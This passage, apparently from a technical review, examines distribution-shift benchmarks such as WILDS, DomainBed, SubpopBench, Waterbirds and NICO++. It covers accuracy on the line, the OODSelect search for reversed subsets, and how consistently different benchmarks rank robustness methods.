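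This makes selection by ID accuracy risky for research on robustness. A study that keeps only the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy from each run discards the models that could have revealed a trade-off. In the example with $s$ and $u$, suppose that $u$ becomes uninformative in the new domain. A model that uses both features scores 92% ID and 76% OOD, and a model that uses only $s$ scores 84% on both. Selection by ID accuracy would always choose the first model, so a plot of the selected models would omit the second.

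The results of Miller and colleagues are compatible with those of Teney and colleagues, because the former describe models that people ordinarily train and the latter include models that people could train but usually don't. A developer choosing among a dozen ordinary networks for next year's satellite images can rely quite well on the linear trend between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, but a researcher can't use it to find out whether a more robust model exists.

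### The 2025 audit of benchmarks

If a strong line suggests that a benchmark does not penalize spurious features, researchers can check benchmarks by looking for such a line. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* does this with datasets from WILDS and from DomainBed, a collection of older image datasets such as PACS and Terra Incognita. Most of the datasets showed accuracy on the line, which suggests that they are misspecified for testing reliance on spurious correlations, and only a few were well specified. Stanford HAI reports that the audit also included CivilComments and found there that spurious correlations are a concern for language models too.

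Its main recommendation is that researchers should prefer benchmarks without accuracy on the line. This is good advice for auditing spurious correlations if they also check why the line is missing. Camelyon17 would qualify on the missing line alone, though similar patches may explain some of its scatter. Sanyal and colleagues showed that memorized label noise can contribute to a falling line. The advice would be wrong for a forecast, because FMoW-wilds has a strong line and its OOD score is still a sensible estimate of accuracy on satellite images from those later years.

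The audit also led to a warning against averaging results over datasets. Suppose a method gains two points on each of nine misspecified datasets and loses ten points on one that breaks a spurious correlation. Its average gain is 0.8 points, even though it did worse on the only dataset that tests reliance on spurious correlations.

#### Average and worst-group scores

Scoring models on their worst group can change the relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift, but the relationship sometimes stays linear. The $R^2$ of 0.984 on FMoW-wilds, for example, is for accuracy in the worst region. If the same improvements in image recognition help every region, accuracy in the worst region rises along with the rest.

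Sagawa and colleagues designed Waterbirds to expose reliance on backgrounds, yet among their three ERM models, those with higher average accuracy also did better on the worst group. But when they adjusted group DRO for the size of each group, worst-group accuracy rose and average accuracy fell.

These are only a handful of models, but they show that accuracy under shift can rise with ordinary accuracy among ERM models, while the same benchmark shows a trade-off between the two once methods that use the background less are included. An audit of a dataset should therefore include such methods and report average and worst-group accuracy separately.

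### OODSelect: searching for hidden reversals

The theory section showed that a test set with a strong line can contain a part where the background misleads the better models. Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect, a method for finding such parts without knowing in advance what the examples in them have in common.

1. Train many varied models on the same ID data and measure each one's accuracy on fresh ID data. Salaudeen and colleagues used between 710 and 4,200 models per dataset.
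2. Record whether each model $i$ gets each OOD example $j$ right, with $Z_{ij}=1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Decide how many examples, $S$, the subset should contain, and give each example a weight $s_j$ between 0 and 1. Model $i$'s accuracy on the weighted subset is $\sum_j s_jZ_{ij}/\sum_j s_j$.
4. Adjust the weights by gradient descent to make the correlation $r$ between ID accuracy and subset accuracy, both on the probit scale, as low as possible, while keeping the total weight close to $S$:

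$$\min_{s}\;\; r(s)+\lambda\Big(S-\sum_j s_j\Big)^2.$$

5. Calculate the correlation again with models that played no part in the search.

Salaudeen and colleagues applied the method to chest X-rays from several hospital systems and to six other test sets. For each, the table shows the largest subset they found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

| Test set | Examples | Largest reversed subset | Share |
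|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, a new hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| CivilComments-wilds | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon17-wilds, fifth hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS (photographs from a different collection) | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Camelyon17-wilds, fourth hospital | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% |
| Terra Incognita, a new camera | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS (sketches) | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

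In Terra Incognita, the correlation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift was 0.89 on all the pictures from the new camera and −0.77 on a selected subset of 1,000. For chest X-rays, it was 0.86 on the full set and −0.60 on a selected subset of 55,000. Selecting a subset does not always produce a large reversal. On sketches from PACS, the correlation was about zero on a subset of 60% of the images.

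The threshold of −0.3 is lenient, since a correlation of that size corresponds to an $R^2$ of 0.09, far below the values above 0.98 in the 2021 study. A correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose. It would be just as negative if they lost one point or thirty. Some models scored near or below chance on the selected images in Terra Incognita, while all of them stayed above chance on Camelyon17.

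### Could the search produce reversals by chance?

Given a fixed set of models, a search over tens of thousands of examples can easily find a subset on which a less accurate model outscores a more accurate one. Suppose one model gets 80% of the test images right and another gets 60%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 48% of the images, only the better one on 32%, only the worse one on 12%, and neither on 8%. If the search removes just over 20% of the test set, all from the images that only the better model got right, the worse model scores higher on the just under 80% that remain.

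This reversal would disappear with two new models whose errors are independent of the old models' errors, because the selection would be unrelated to the new models' mistakes. The most important check is therefore step 5, in which Salaudeen and colleagues measured the correlation on held-out models. If the reversal persists there, it must come from mistakes that the old and new models share.

The models might share mistakes only because their architectures are similar, as with two sizes of ResNet. To test this, Salaudeen and colleagues ran their search using some architecture families and measured the correlation using others. The reversals changed in strength but did not disappear. Their example is the chest X-rays, which had the strongest reversal to begin with.

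They made several other comparisons:

- Random subsets kept the strong positive correlation of the full test set.
- The hardest examples had a correlation near zero, as the theory section noted, so difficulty alone did not produce the reversals.
- Rank correlation, which a few unusual models cannot dominate, showed similar trends.
- Subsets of the examples least similar to the ID data, as judged by the image model CLIP, often had positive correlations. Unfamiliar appearance is therefore not enough to explain the reversals.
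- Subsets of different sizes overlapped more than chance would predict, even though each came from a separate search.

Together, these checks make chance an unlikely explanation for the large reversals, but the cause could be wrong labels in the test set rather than a spurious correlation. In a task with two classes, a better model is more likely to give the true answer for a mislabelled image and so be marked wrong. A search could collect such images, along with images that nearly every model gets right, and produce a negative correlation. The comparison with the hardest examples does not rule this out, because those examples also include images that are hard for every model. Radiologists could test this explanation by relabelling a sample of the selected X-rays.

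### What the selected examples have in common

A reversed subset is most useful to a developer if it corresponds to a recognizable group of patients or pictures. In Salaudeen and colleagues' example from Terra Incognita, the selected pictures include bobcats that are partly hidden or photographed in infrared. The pictures left out show bobcats centered in the frame in daylight, like those in the training data.

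The chest X-rays come with medical records. Images with no finding were about equally common in the selected subset (39%) and the full test set (38%), so a change in the balance of the two classes does not explain the reversal. The label "Pleural Other", for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs, applied to 68% of the selected images and 61% of the full set. Because the subset contains 77% of the data, the rate among the images left out must be only about 38%. The subset also differed in sex, race and the presence of support devices such as tubes.

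These differences suggest where to look for a shortcut, but they do not identify one. Salaudeen and colleagues also tried using language models to describe the selected images in other datasets, but the descriptions, such as "extreme weather conditions", were inconsistent and unreliable. Shortcuts are even harder to identify in tissue slides, because a model may use features that people cannot see or name.

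MIT IMES's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* describes a practical use for the method, in which a hospital finds the patients for whom a model does poorly and uses this information to improve it. The selected images are real, but as with ImageNet-A, which ones are selected depends on the results of a particular collection of models. A hospital should therefore use the accuracy on such a subset to decide what to investigate, not to forecast how the model will perform, because no hospital will receive exactly that mixture of patients.

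The reversals weaken a common inference from accuracy on the line, that harmful spurious correlations must be rare. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in an early version that the positive correlation is often an artifact of combining different kinds of OOD examples, but in the version published at NeurIPS they wrote that it can be such an artifact. The cautious wording fits the evidence better, because seven test sets are too few to show how common the problem is, and it barely appears in PACS.

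### Are the tests still out-of-distribution for web-trained models?

Most of these benchmarks were built when a model's training images were known. Many models now start from weights that someone else pretrained on images from the web. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that the usual definition of domain generalization requires an unseen test domain but does not address pretrained weights, which can leak information about that domain.

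PACS tests whether a model trained on photographs, cartoons and paintings can recognize sketches. The web contains many sketches, so a model pretrained on web images has already seen some, though they make up a small share of its training data. For that model, PACS measures subpopulation shift rather than domain generalization. This is true even if none of the test images were on the web. If they were, the model may also have memorized some of the answers.

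Pretraining's effect on the line varies by dataset. Miller and colleagues found that models pretrained on ImageNet had higher ID and OOD accuracy on satellite images but stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch. On iWildCam, pretrained models followed a different line. They suspect that ImageNet's photographs, which are taken from many angles, help models handle new camera positions in iWildCam, whereas satellite images are all taken from directly above.

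They also used ImageNet models to classify CIFAR-10 images without any training on CIFAR-10. These models should have no bias towards the original CIFAR-10 test set over the rebuilt one. They still lost accuracy on the rebuilt set, but less than ordinary CIFAR-10 models. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the original data, and part from the new images being harder.

Web pretraining makes effective robustness hard to interpret, because the baseline models did not have the extra data. A model may lie above the line because it learned features that carry over to new domains, or because its training data already contained the test domain. In the theory of Miller and colleagues, a model can lie above the line by using information in its pretraining data about the direction of the shift. The direct way to separate the two explanations is to remove images like the test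 images from the pretraining data, retrain the model and measure how much of the advantage remains. This is expensive, and outsiders cannot do it if a company does not release its data.

A benchmark that overlaps with a model's pretraining data can still help predict how well the model will work in use. If a company plans to use a web-trained model to recognize sketches, it needs to know the model's accuracy on new sketches. But that accuracy is weak evidence of how the model will perform on images that are rare on the web, such as scans from a new type of medical device.

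### Estimating the line without labels

A developer who expects the line to hold in a new domain still needs its slope and intercept, and fitting them normally takes labelled OOD data. However, the developer can measure agreement, the share of inputs on which two models give the same answer, without labels. On some shifts, OOD agreement rises with ID agreement along the same line as accuracy, a pattern called agreement on the line. In those cases, the developer can fit the line to agreement and use it to estimate a model's OOD accuracy from its ID accuracy.

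In *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data*, Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter (2025) prove that the scatter of agreement around its line must grow at least in proportion to the scatter of accuracy. In their setting, a developer who sees a tight agreement line can therefore expect accuracy to lie close to a line as well. Their experiments on corrupted CIFAR-10 images support the theory.

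A shared spurious cue can defeat the method. Suppose again that every model recognizes cows and camels only by the background, and guesses when it fails to read it. If two models read the background in shares $t_1$ and $t_2$ of the photographs, independently of each other, they agree on a share

$$\frac{1+t_1t_2}{2}$$

of them. This share does not depend on whether the background is right, so agreement is the same in every domain. The agreement line is perfect, and it implies no loss of accuracy at all. But if the background is right 85% of the time in training and 60% in the new domain, a model that always reads it falls from 85% to 60%. The models keep agreeing because they make the same mistakes.

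Real models rarely all rely so completely on a single cue, but Yang and colleagues found that many of the same features misled vision-language models from different companies. A few dozen labels from the new domain would usually be enough to reveal such a large drop in accuracy, as in the example with ten hospitals.

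## Comparisons of benchmarks: do they rank methods alike?

A developer who wants a robust model usually relies on published benchmark results to narrow down dozens of training methods. This works only if the methods that do best on a benchmark also do best on the developer's own data. Comparing how different benchmarks rank the same methods gives some idea of how well the results carry over to other data.

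### DomainBed and the effect of averaging

By 2020, researchers had published more than thirty domain generalization methods but had tested them with different networks, datasets and tuning procedures. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with ERM under the same conditions. Its testbed, DomainBed, began with seven image datasets: Colored MNIST, a set of rotated digits, the camera-trap pictures of Terra Incognita, and four collections that mix sources or styles, such as PACS. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz held out one domain at a time, trained on the others and tried 20 random combinations of settings for each method. They repeated the study three times and trained 45,900 networks in total.

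When they chose settings using held-out data from the training domains, ERM averaged 67.0% over the seven datasets. The best method, CORAL, averaged 67.2% and the worst, group DRO, 65.5%. They also tried two other ways of choosing settings, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one point under any of the three.

However, an average over datasets can hide large differences. Of the seven datasets, only Colored MNIST was built to reverse a correlation. A method that gains 14 points there and nothing elsewhere raises its mean by 14/7 = 2 points, the same as a method that gains two points on every dataset. The Colored MNIST score is also an average over three held-out domains, only one of which reverses the correlation between colour and label found in both of its training domains. A 14-point gain on the dataset could therefore come from a 42-point gain in that domain alone.

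When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using data from the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% on Colored MNIST and ERM 58.5%, but IRM was 1.8 points worse on average on the other six datasets. The overall means were 69.2% for IRM and 68.9% for ERM, so the two methods would look interchangeable from the means alone.

In DomainBed, all nine methods scored between 51.5% and 52.0% on Colored MNIST when settings were chosen in the usual way, so the only dataset designed to test for a spurious correlation had almost no influence on the ranking. DomainBed is therefore good evidence that specialized methods add little when the style or source of pictures changes, but much weaker evidence about how they perform when a correlation no longer holds.

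Rankings on these datasets also depend on the network that training starts from. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* reran ten methods on five datasets. Under the old protocol, methods started from a network trained on ImageNet's labels. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four styles, retraining only that network's last layer gave 67.9% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for retraining all of it. Much of the accuracy therefore came from pretraining. The new protocol starts from networks pretrained without labels and, where a dataset has enough domains, tests each model on two unseen domains.

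With the same architecture as before, RSC, which during training hides the features that a model relies on most, rose from seventh to second. Fishr, which encourages invariance across domains, fell from third to eighth. Many of the methods had similar scores, so small changes in score could move a method several places. Fishr went from 0.6 points above ERM to 0.3 points below it. SWAD, which averages a model's weights over the course of training, came first under both protocols, 3.3 points above ERM each time.

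### SubpopBench: improvement on some shifts and not others

Grouping datasets by the kind of shift they contain gives a more useful comparison than an overall average. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, did this with SubpopBench, a comparison of 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, for which they trained more than 10,000 models. They describe each input $x$ by its stable features $x_{\text{core}}$ and its attributes $a$, such as the background, and write the probability of a label $y$ as

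$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y).$$

The middle factor describes how attributes relate to labels, and the last describes how common each label is. Spurious correlations and attribute imbalance, where some attributes are rare, both distort the middle factor in training. Class imbalance, where some labels are rare, distorts the last factor. In the remaining case, attribute generalization, the test data contain attributes that never occur in training.

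The table shows worst-group accuracy on seven of the datasets when methods had no information about attributes. A dataset can contain several shifts.

| Dataset | Shifts | ERM | Best of 16 other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Spurious correlation, attribute and class imbalance | 69.1% | 89.0% |
| CelebA | Spurious correlation, class imbalance | 57.6% | 74.1% |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Attribute and class imbalance | 41.7% | 75.8% |
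| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | Attribute imbalance | 68.6% | 68.7% |
| MultiNLI | Attribute imbalance | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| NICO++ (objects in varied surroundings) | Attribute and class imbalance, unseen attributes | 35.0% | 38.0% |
| Living17 (animals) | Unseen attributes | 27.7% | 33.1% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that existing methods help with spurious correlations and class imbalance but not with the other two shifts. The large gains fit this conclusion. Living17 is a partial exception because one method gained 5.4 points there, but choosing the best of 16 methods inflates that figure.

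They also tested which part of the network needs to change. Keeping ERM's features and retraining only the final classifier on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets with mainly spurious correlations and by 11.9 points on those with mainly class imbalance. It made no difference under attribute imbalance, and lowered accuracy by 0.4 points when the test data had attributes absent from training. This suggests that a network trained on Waterbirds has learned to recognize the birds but gives the background too much weight in its final layer. Rebalancing can correct those weights, but it can't add examples of backgrounds missing from the training data.

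Even on a single dataset, the ranking of methods can depend on the measure. On CelebA, where the task is to tell whether a person has blond hair, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from ERM's 62.6% to 89.0% when methods could use group labels. But worst-class precision, the lowest share of correct predictions among a model's predictions of any one class, fell from 76.4% to 61.5%. Yang and colleagues found the same trade-off on other datasets. A hospital that follows up every positive prediction with an invasive test might prefer the method with higher precision, even if its worst-group accuracy is lower.

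### The best method on Waterbirds was second worst on NICO++

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024), in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, used the SubpopBench results to compare benchmarks. Across methods, scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++. DFR, which retrains the last layer of an ERM network on balanced data, was the best method on Waterbirds with 91.0% and the second worst on NICO++ with 23.7%.

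This reversal depends on the methods having group labels, as they did in the experiments that produced these scores. Without group labels, DFR came first on both datasets. A likely reason is that NICO++ has 60 classes and six kinds of surroundings, which makes 360 groups, some with no training images. Balancing so many groups leaves little data for retraining. Without group labels, DFR balances only the 60 classes.

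Removing a single method can also change the correlations a lot. Across the 19 methods with published scores, the correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is −0.15, but +0.18 without DFR. The correlation between Waterbirds and CelebA rises from 0.38 to 0.70 without MMD, which scored 83.9% on Waterbirds and 24.4% on CelebA. Chance also affects the rankings on NICO++. Four methods scored exactly 40.0% there in every run, which suggests that the worst group had only a handful of test images, so one more correct answer could move a method several places.

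The benchmarks rank most methods more consistently than one would expect from the headline correlations. The exceptions still matter to developers, because a leaderboard's top method may be one of them.

### Three requirements for a benchmark

Bell and colleagues propose that a benchmark for spurious correlations should meet three requirements:

- *ERM failure*: a model trained with ERM should do much worse on some groups than on others. They measure this by the standard deviation of its accuracy across groups.
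- *Discriminative power*: different methods should get different scores. The measure is the standard deviation of worst-group accuracy across methods.
- *Convergent validity*: the benchmark should rank methods much as similar benchmarks do, and less like dissimilar ones.

Testing convergent validity requires a measure of how similar two benchmarks are. The correlation between the attribute and the label in the training data is an incomplete measure because it doesn't account for what a model can learn. If random noise replaced every background in Waterbirds, the recorded background labels ("land" and "water") would still correlate with the type of bird, but no model could use the backgrounds to predict it.

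Bell and colleagues therefore compare two trained models. $M_{\text{ERM}}$ is free to use the spurious correlation. $M_{\text{RW}}$ has the same architecture, but its training gives more weight to examples from small groups, which penalizes reliance on the correlation. Their statistic $K$ compares the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels $Y$ of the inputs $X$ in the worst test group:

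$$K=\log\frac{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{RW}})}{P(Y\mid X,M_{\text{ERM}})}.$$

A high $K$ means the reweighted model does much better on that group, so the spurious correlation caused much of the task's difficulty. A $K$ near zero means reweighting makes little difference, and a negative $K$ means it hurts performance. The size of the published values suggests they are averages per example. If so, and if the logarithm is natural, Waterbirds' value of 1.32 would fit an ERM model that gives the right answer a probability of 20% and a reweighted model that gives it 75%.

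$K$ behaved as intended in several checks. It rose when Bell and colleagues strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and CelebA or added noise to the birds, and it fell when they added noise to the backgrounds. They also built two new datasets with the same group sizes as Waterbirds. Citybirds, which puts the birds in front of urban or rural scenes, had the same $K$ as Waterbirds. In the other dataset, the task is to tell animals from plants, and the groups differ by whether the photograph comes from Asia or Europe. Continents are hard to recognize from such pictures, and $K$ was only 0.22.

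The table shows the results. The convergent-validity score is how much a benchmark's correlation with other benchmarks falls per unit of difference in $K$, so higher is better.

| Benchmark | $K$ | ERM failure | Discriminative power | Convergent validity | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 | Passes |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 | Passes |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 | Passes |
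| CheXpert | 1.35 | 31.52 | 22.94 | 0.33 | Passes |
| CivilComments | 1.00 | 19.40 | 8.06 | 0.30 | Passes |
| Colored MNIST | 0.80 | 35.68 | 22.45 | 0.24 | Passes |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors) | 0.18 | 9.84 | 2.95 | 0.15 | Passes |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 | Fails all three |
| Animals or plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 | Fails convergent validity |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 | Fails convergent validity |

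They also treat NICO++ as valid, although its $K$ of −0.47 suggests that its difficulty doesn't come from spurious correlations. Yang and colleagues likewise list no spurious correlation among its shifts. Waterbirds and NICO++ may rank some methods differently because they test different things.

ImageNetBG fails because it uses the ImageNet-9 pictures without swapped backgrounds and has no background labels, so its groups are just the classes. Its failure is therefore not evidence against the background-swap test itself.

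The verdict on MultiNLI is less convincing. In SubpopBench, group DRO with group labels raised worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI from 66.8% to 76.0%, so a method designed for spurious correlations does help on this benchmark. Bell and colleagues warn that $K$ is not comparable between image and text models. But only two of their benchmarks consist of text, so the convergent-validity scores of those two must rest partly on comparisons with image benchmarks. They stress that they are criticizing the use of MultiNLI for a purpose its makers did not intend, not the dataset itself.

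### Choosing the benchmark most like one's own data

Based on these results, Bell and colleagues propose that a developer calculate $K$ for their own dataset, find the valid benchmark with the closest $K$, and use the method that did best on it. To test this procedure, they treated each of eight datasets in turn as the developer's own. One was Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household objects from around the world, which they divided into 42 classes and grouped by region.

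They compared the recipe with two simpler rules. One is to use the method with the best average over all benchmarks, which was group DRO. The other is to use the method with the best average over valid benchmarks only, which was resampling (drawing equally from each group in training). The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Developer's dataset | Best average, all benchmarks | Best average, valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
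|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.22% | 85.37% | 87.41% (from CheXpert) |
| CheXpert | 71.82% | 74.21% | 73.95% (from Citybirds) |
| Citybirds | 89.46% | 88.16% | 88.52% (from Waterbirds) |
| Colored MNIST | 70.83% | 70.99% | 71.09% (from Waterbirds) |
| MetaShift | 75.90% | 80.00% | 72.31% (from Colored MNIST) |
| NICO++ | 33.33% | 35.56% | 35.56% (from MetaShift) |
| Waterbirds | 84.79% | 85.57% | 86.68% (from Citybirds) |
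| Dollar Street | 58.65% | 58.81% | 59.25% (from NICO++) |
| Average | 71.5% | 72.3% | 71.8% |

Using the closest benchmark gave the best result on five of the eight datasets, counting one tie. On average, though, it did half a point worse than the rule that averages over valid benchmarks, because of a 7.7-point loss on MetaShift. On Dollar Street it gained 0.6 points over group DRO, too little to show that the approach works. There is somewhat better support for leaving out invalid benchmarks before averaging.

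The single best method is hard to predict, even from a similar benchmark. Citybirds and Waterbirds use the same birds, group sizes and generating program, but reweighting did best on Citybirds and LISA, which trains on blends of examples, did best on Waterbirds. A developer would do better to take several methods that scored well on a similar benchmark and compare them on their own data. Bell and colleagues found that reweighting, resampling, group DRO and CRT, which retrains the classifier on balanced data, scored consistently well across benchmarks.

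The recipe also requires group labels, both to train the reweighted model and to find the worst group. A developer who has these labels can compare the methods directly, so $K$'s main advantage is that it requires two trained models instead of dozens. Errors in the labels make $K$ less reliable, and it cannot reveal a shortcut that nobody has labelled. Dollar Street's low $K$, for example, is based on differences between regions, so it provides little information about other shortcuts in the photographs.

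### Does agreement show that a benchmark is valid?

If two benchmarks rank methods alike, their scores are unlikely to be just noise, but the benchmarks could share a flaw. A method that helps networks recognize small birds would do well on both Waterbirds and Citybirds, even if it didn't reduce reliance on backgrounds. Two benchmarks can also rank methods alike because better pretraining raises scores on both. Yang and colleagues found that pretraining a vision transformer on 3.6 billion Instagram images instead of ImageNet raised its worst-group accuracy under ERM from 51.2% to 82.7% on Waterbirds and from 20.0% to 50.0% on NICO++. These gains don't show that the two benchmarks measure the same kind of robustness.

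Convergent validity is a stricter test than agreement alone, because it also requires agreement to weaken as benchmarks differ more in $K$. But a benchmark could fail because it is the only one that tests for a particular kind of shortcut, in which case its disagreement with the others would be a reason to keep it.

Better evidence would come from models whose reliance on a cue is known. For example, a tester could train four networks on pictures of birds, with the background matching the bird in 50% of pictures for the first network and in 70%, 90% and 99% for the others, then swap the backgrounds to measure how much each network relies on them. A valid benchmark for that cue should rank the networks by their reliance on it, even if other benchmarks rank them differently.

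### Do constructed shifts predict natural ones?

Constructed tests are easy to make, because a program can alter pictures that already have labels. They would be more useful if they also predicted how models perform under natural shifts. Most of the evidence on this concerns synthetic corruptions, such as artificial noise, blur or fog. These are also constructed, but they usually make an image harder to make out without breaking a link between a cue and the label.

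Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, measured how much accuracy 21 ImageNet models lost on corrupted pictures and on five other test sets. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such as blurs and changes in lighting, by whether training on one corruption also protected a model against another. They then built many small benchmarks from these corruptions and correlated the models' losses on them with their losses on the five other test sets.

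| Other test set | ImageNet-C (15 corruptions) | ImageNet-P (slight changes in sequence) | Three corruptions from each category |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2, the rebuilt test set | 0.857 | 0.920 | 0.785 |
| ObjectNet | 0.807 | 0.823 | 0.796 |
| ImageNet-A, pictures selected as hard | 0.642 | 0.561 | 0.729 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.641 | 0.511 | 0.725 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions | 0.565 | 0.437 | 0.707 |
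| Average | 0.702 | 0.650 | 0.748 |

Giving all six categories equal coverage improved the average correlation, but the best choice of corruptions depended on the target. ImageNet-P was the best predictor for the rebuilt test set and the worst for artistic renditions.

These correlations look much stronger than the weak relationship that Taori and colleagues found between synthetic and natural robustness. One reason may be that they compared effective robustness, which adjusts for ordinary accuracy, whereas Laugros and colleagues used the raw drop in accuracy. Laugros and colleagues report that their models had comparable ordinary accuracy, but the models ranged from a small ResNet-18 to a much larger network with extra training data, so general quality could explain part of the correlation. Even if it explains none, a correlation of 0.702 accounts for only about half of the variation between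 models.

Later work on street scenes found a closer match. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (2025) tested models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street photographs, to label each part of a picture, such as road or pedestrian. The models' average score on synthetic corruptions correlated very strongly with their score on ACDC, a set of real photographs taken in conditions such as fog, snow and darkness. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* (2025) reports the same comparison and infers that researchers need not photograph such conditions.

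That inference is too broad. Several of the synthetic corruptions imitate conditions in ACDC, so we would hope to see a strong correlation. The correlation supports using artificial fog to rank models for driving in real fog, but it does not show that rankings on artificial fog can predict which model will handle another country's road signs, or which tumour detector will work at a new hospital.

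There is less evidence for broken correlations, and it is less encouraging. Among the WILDS datasets, IRM and group DRO beat ERM only on CivilComments. Methods that succeed on a constructed test seem to succeed on natural data mainly when the data contain the same kind of problem and the method can detect it.

### A multimodal comparison from 2026

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows DomainBed's example for models that combine several kinds of input. It uses six datasets and covers three tasks: recognizing actions from video, sound and motion; diagnosing motor faults from vibration and sound; and judging sentiment from video, sound and text. It compares ERM with eight specialized methods, using 7,402 trained networks.

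They conclude that the specialized methods offer only marginal improvements over ERM. This is true for sentiment, where the best method, MOOSA, scored 66.6% and ERM 65.6%, but it understates the gain on motor faults, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Another method, MBCD, was the best on kitchen videos with sound but the worst on motor faults, below ERM. MOOSA was more consistent, ranking first on motor faults, sentiment and a second set of action videos, and second on the kitchen videos.

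Dong and colleagues also added wind noise or blur to the second set of action videos, whose domains are humans, animals and cartoons. SimMMDG fell from second on the clean videos to seventh on the corrupted ones, while MOOSA came first on both. The clean scores of all nine methods lay within about three points of each other, so small differences in how the corruption affected them could easily change their order. The experiment shows that a ranking under one shift may not hold when a second shift is added, though it does not replicate the 2021 correlation study.

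The largest reversal involved models that had not been trained on these datasets. CLIP, an older vision-language model, scored 91.1% on the videos of humans, animals and cartoons, against 71.0% for the best specialized method. On the kitchen videos, it scored 33.0%, against 59.8% for ERM. Dong and colleagues attribute the difference to web pretraining, which covers changes of visual style well but fine distinctions between kitchen actions poorly. Newer models may do better on both, but gaps of 20 points in one direction and 27 in the other are far too large to be noise, and neither developer could use the average of the two scores to choose a model.

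## Documentation and use: what curators say a benchmark is for

A benchmark's curators, who build and document it, usually explain which shifts it covers and how they want it used. People who compare models or methods on it sometimes draw much broader conclusions. For example, they may take a high score on data from a new hospital as proof that a model no longer relies on spurious correlations.

### What the curators say

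Koh and colleagues present WILDS as a complement to constructed tests. They call datasets such as Colored MNIST and Waterbirds important testbeds because each isolates one well-defined shift, which allows a clean analysis. But they caution that these shifts don't generally resemble the ones that arise in practice, and that robustness to one kind of shift may not carry over to another. They cite a method that improved robustness on a standard image dataset but consistently reduced it on satellite images. Three of the WILDS curators, Koh, Sagawa and Percy Liang, also worked on Waterbirds, so they had reason to see a use for both kinds of test.

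Their guidelines for developers limit what a WILDS score can support:

- Developers should test a method on every WILDS dataset to which it applies. But a large improvement on one type of shift alone would still be a substantial advance, because nobody knows whether a single method can handle them all.
- They should report both ID and OOD performance, so that readers can see how much of an OOD gain comes from a better model in general.
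- They should choose settings with the OOD validation data and keep the test data for the final evaluation. This matters most for Camelyon17-wilds, which has only one test hospital.
- To compare training algorithms, they should use the standard networks and no outside data. Other approaches go on a separate leaderboard.

Koh and colleagues also exclude feedback loops, in which a model changes the data it will later receive. For example, fraudsters change their behaviour in response to a fraud detector, and no WILDS dataset tests for that.

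Colored MNIST and Waterbirds have narrower purposes. Colored MNIST is a synthetic task that tests whether a training method can ignore color when color predicts the label better than shape does in training, but its correlation with the label reverses at test time. Sagawa and colleagues made Waterbirds to study groups that a developer can define in advance from a known spurious correlation.

Zhang, He and colleagues, in *NICO++*, describe another aim. Their dataset has more than 230,000 photographs of 80 kinds of object. Ten settings, such as grass, water and dim light, occur with every kind of object, and each kind has ten more of its own. They want a large change in the inputs between training and test (covariate shift) but little change in the correct label for a given input (concept shift). They support this choice with a bound on the error of a model $h$,

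$$\varepsilon_{\text{test}}(h)\le\varepsilon_{\text{train}}(h)+M_{\text{cov}}+M_{\text{cpt}},$$

where $M_{\text{cov}}$ measures how much the inputs differ and $M_{\text{cpt}}$ measures how much the two domains' labelling rules disagree. A large $M_{\text{cov}}$ leaves room for good and bad methods to get different scores. A large $M_{\text{cpt}}$ means that the test data follow a rule that the model could not have learned from the training data.

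Colored MNIST does as badly as possible by this standard, because reversing the colours changes the most likely label of every image. But the reversal also makes it well specified for exposing reliance on colour. Waterbirds fits both standards better, because only the backgrounds change.

| Benchmark | What its curators wanted to test | What a good score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | Whether training can ignore a cue that reverses | The model relies little on colour |
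| Waterbirds | Accuracy on known groups with misleading backgrounds | The model relies little on land and water backgrounds |
| WILDS | Performance under shifts from real applications | The model carries over to domains like those in the test |
| NICO++ | Recognition of objects in many new settings | The model recognizes these objects in settings absent from training |

### What recent papers conclude from the scores

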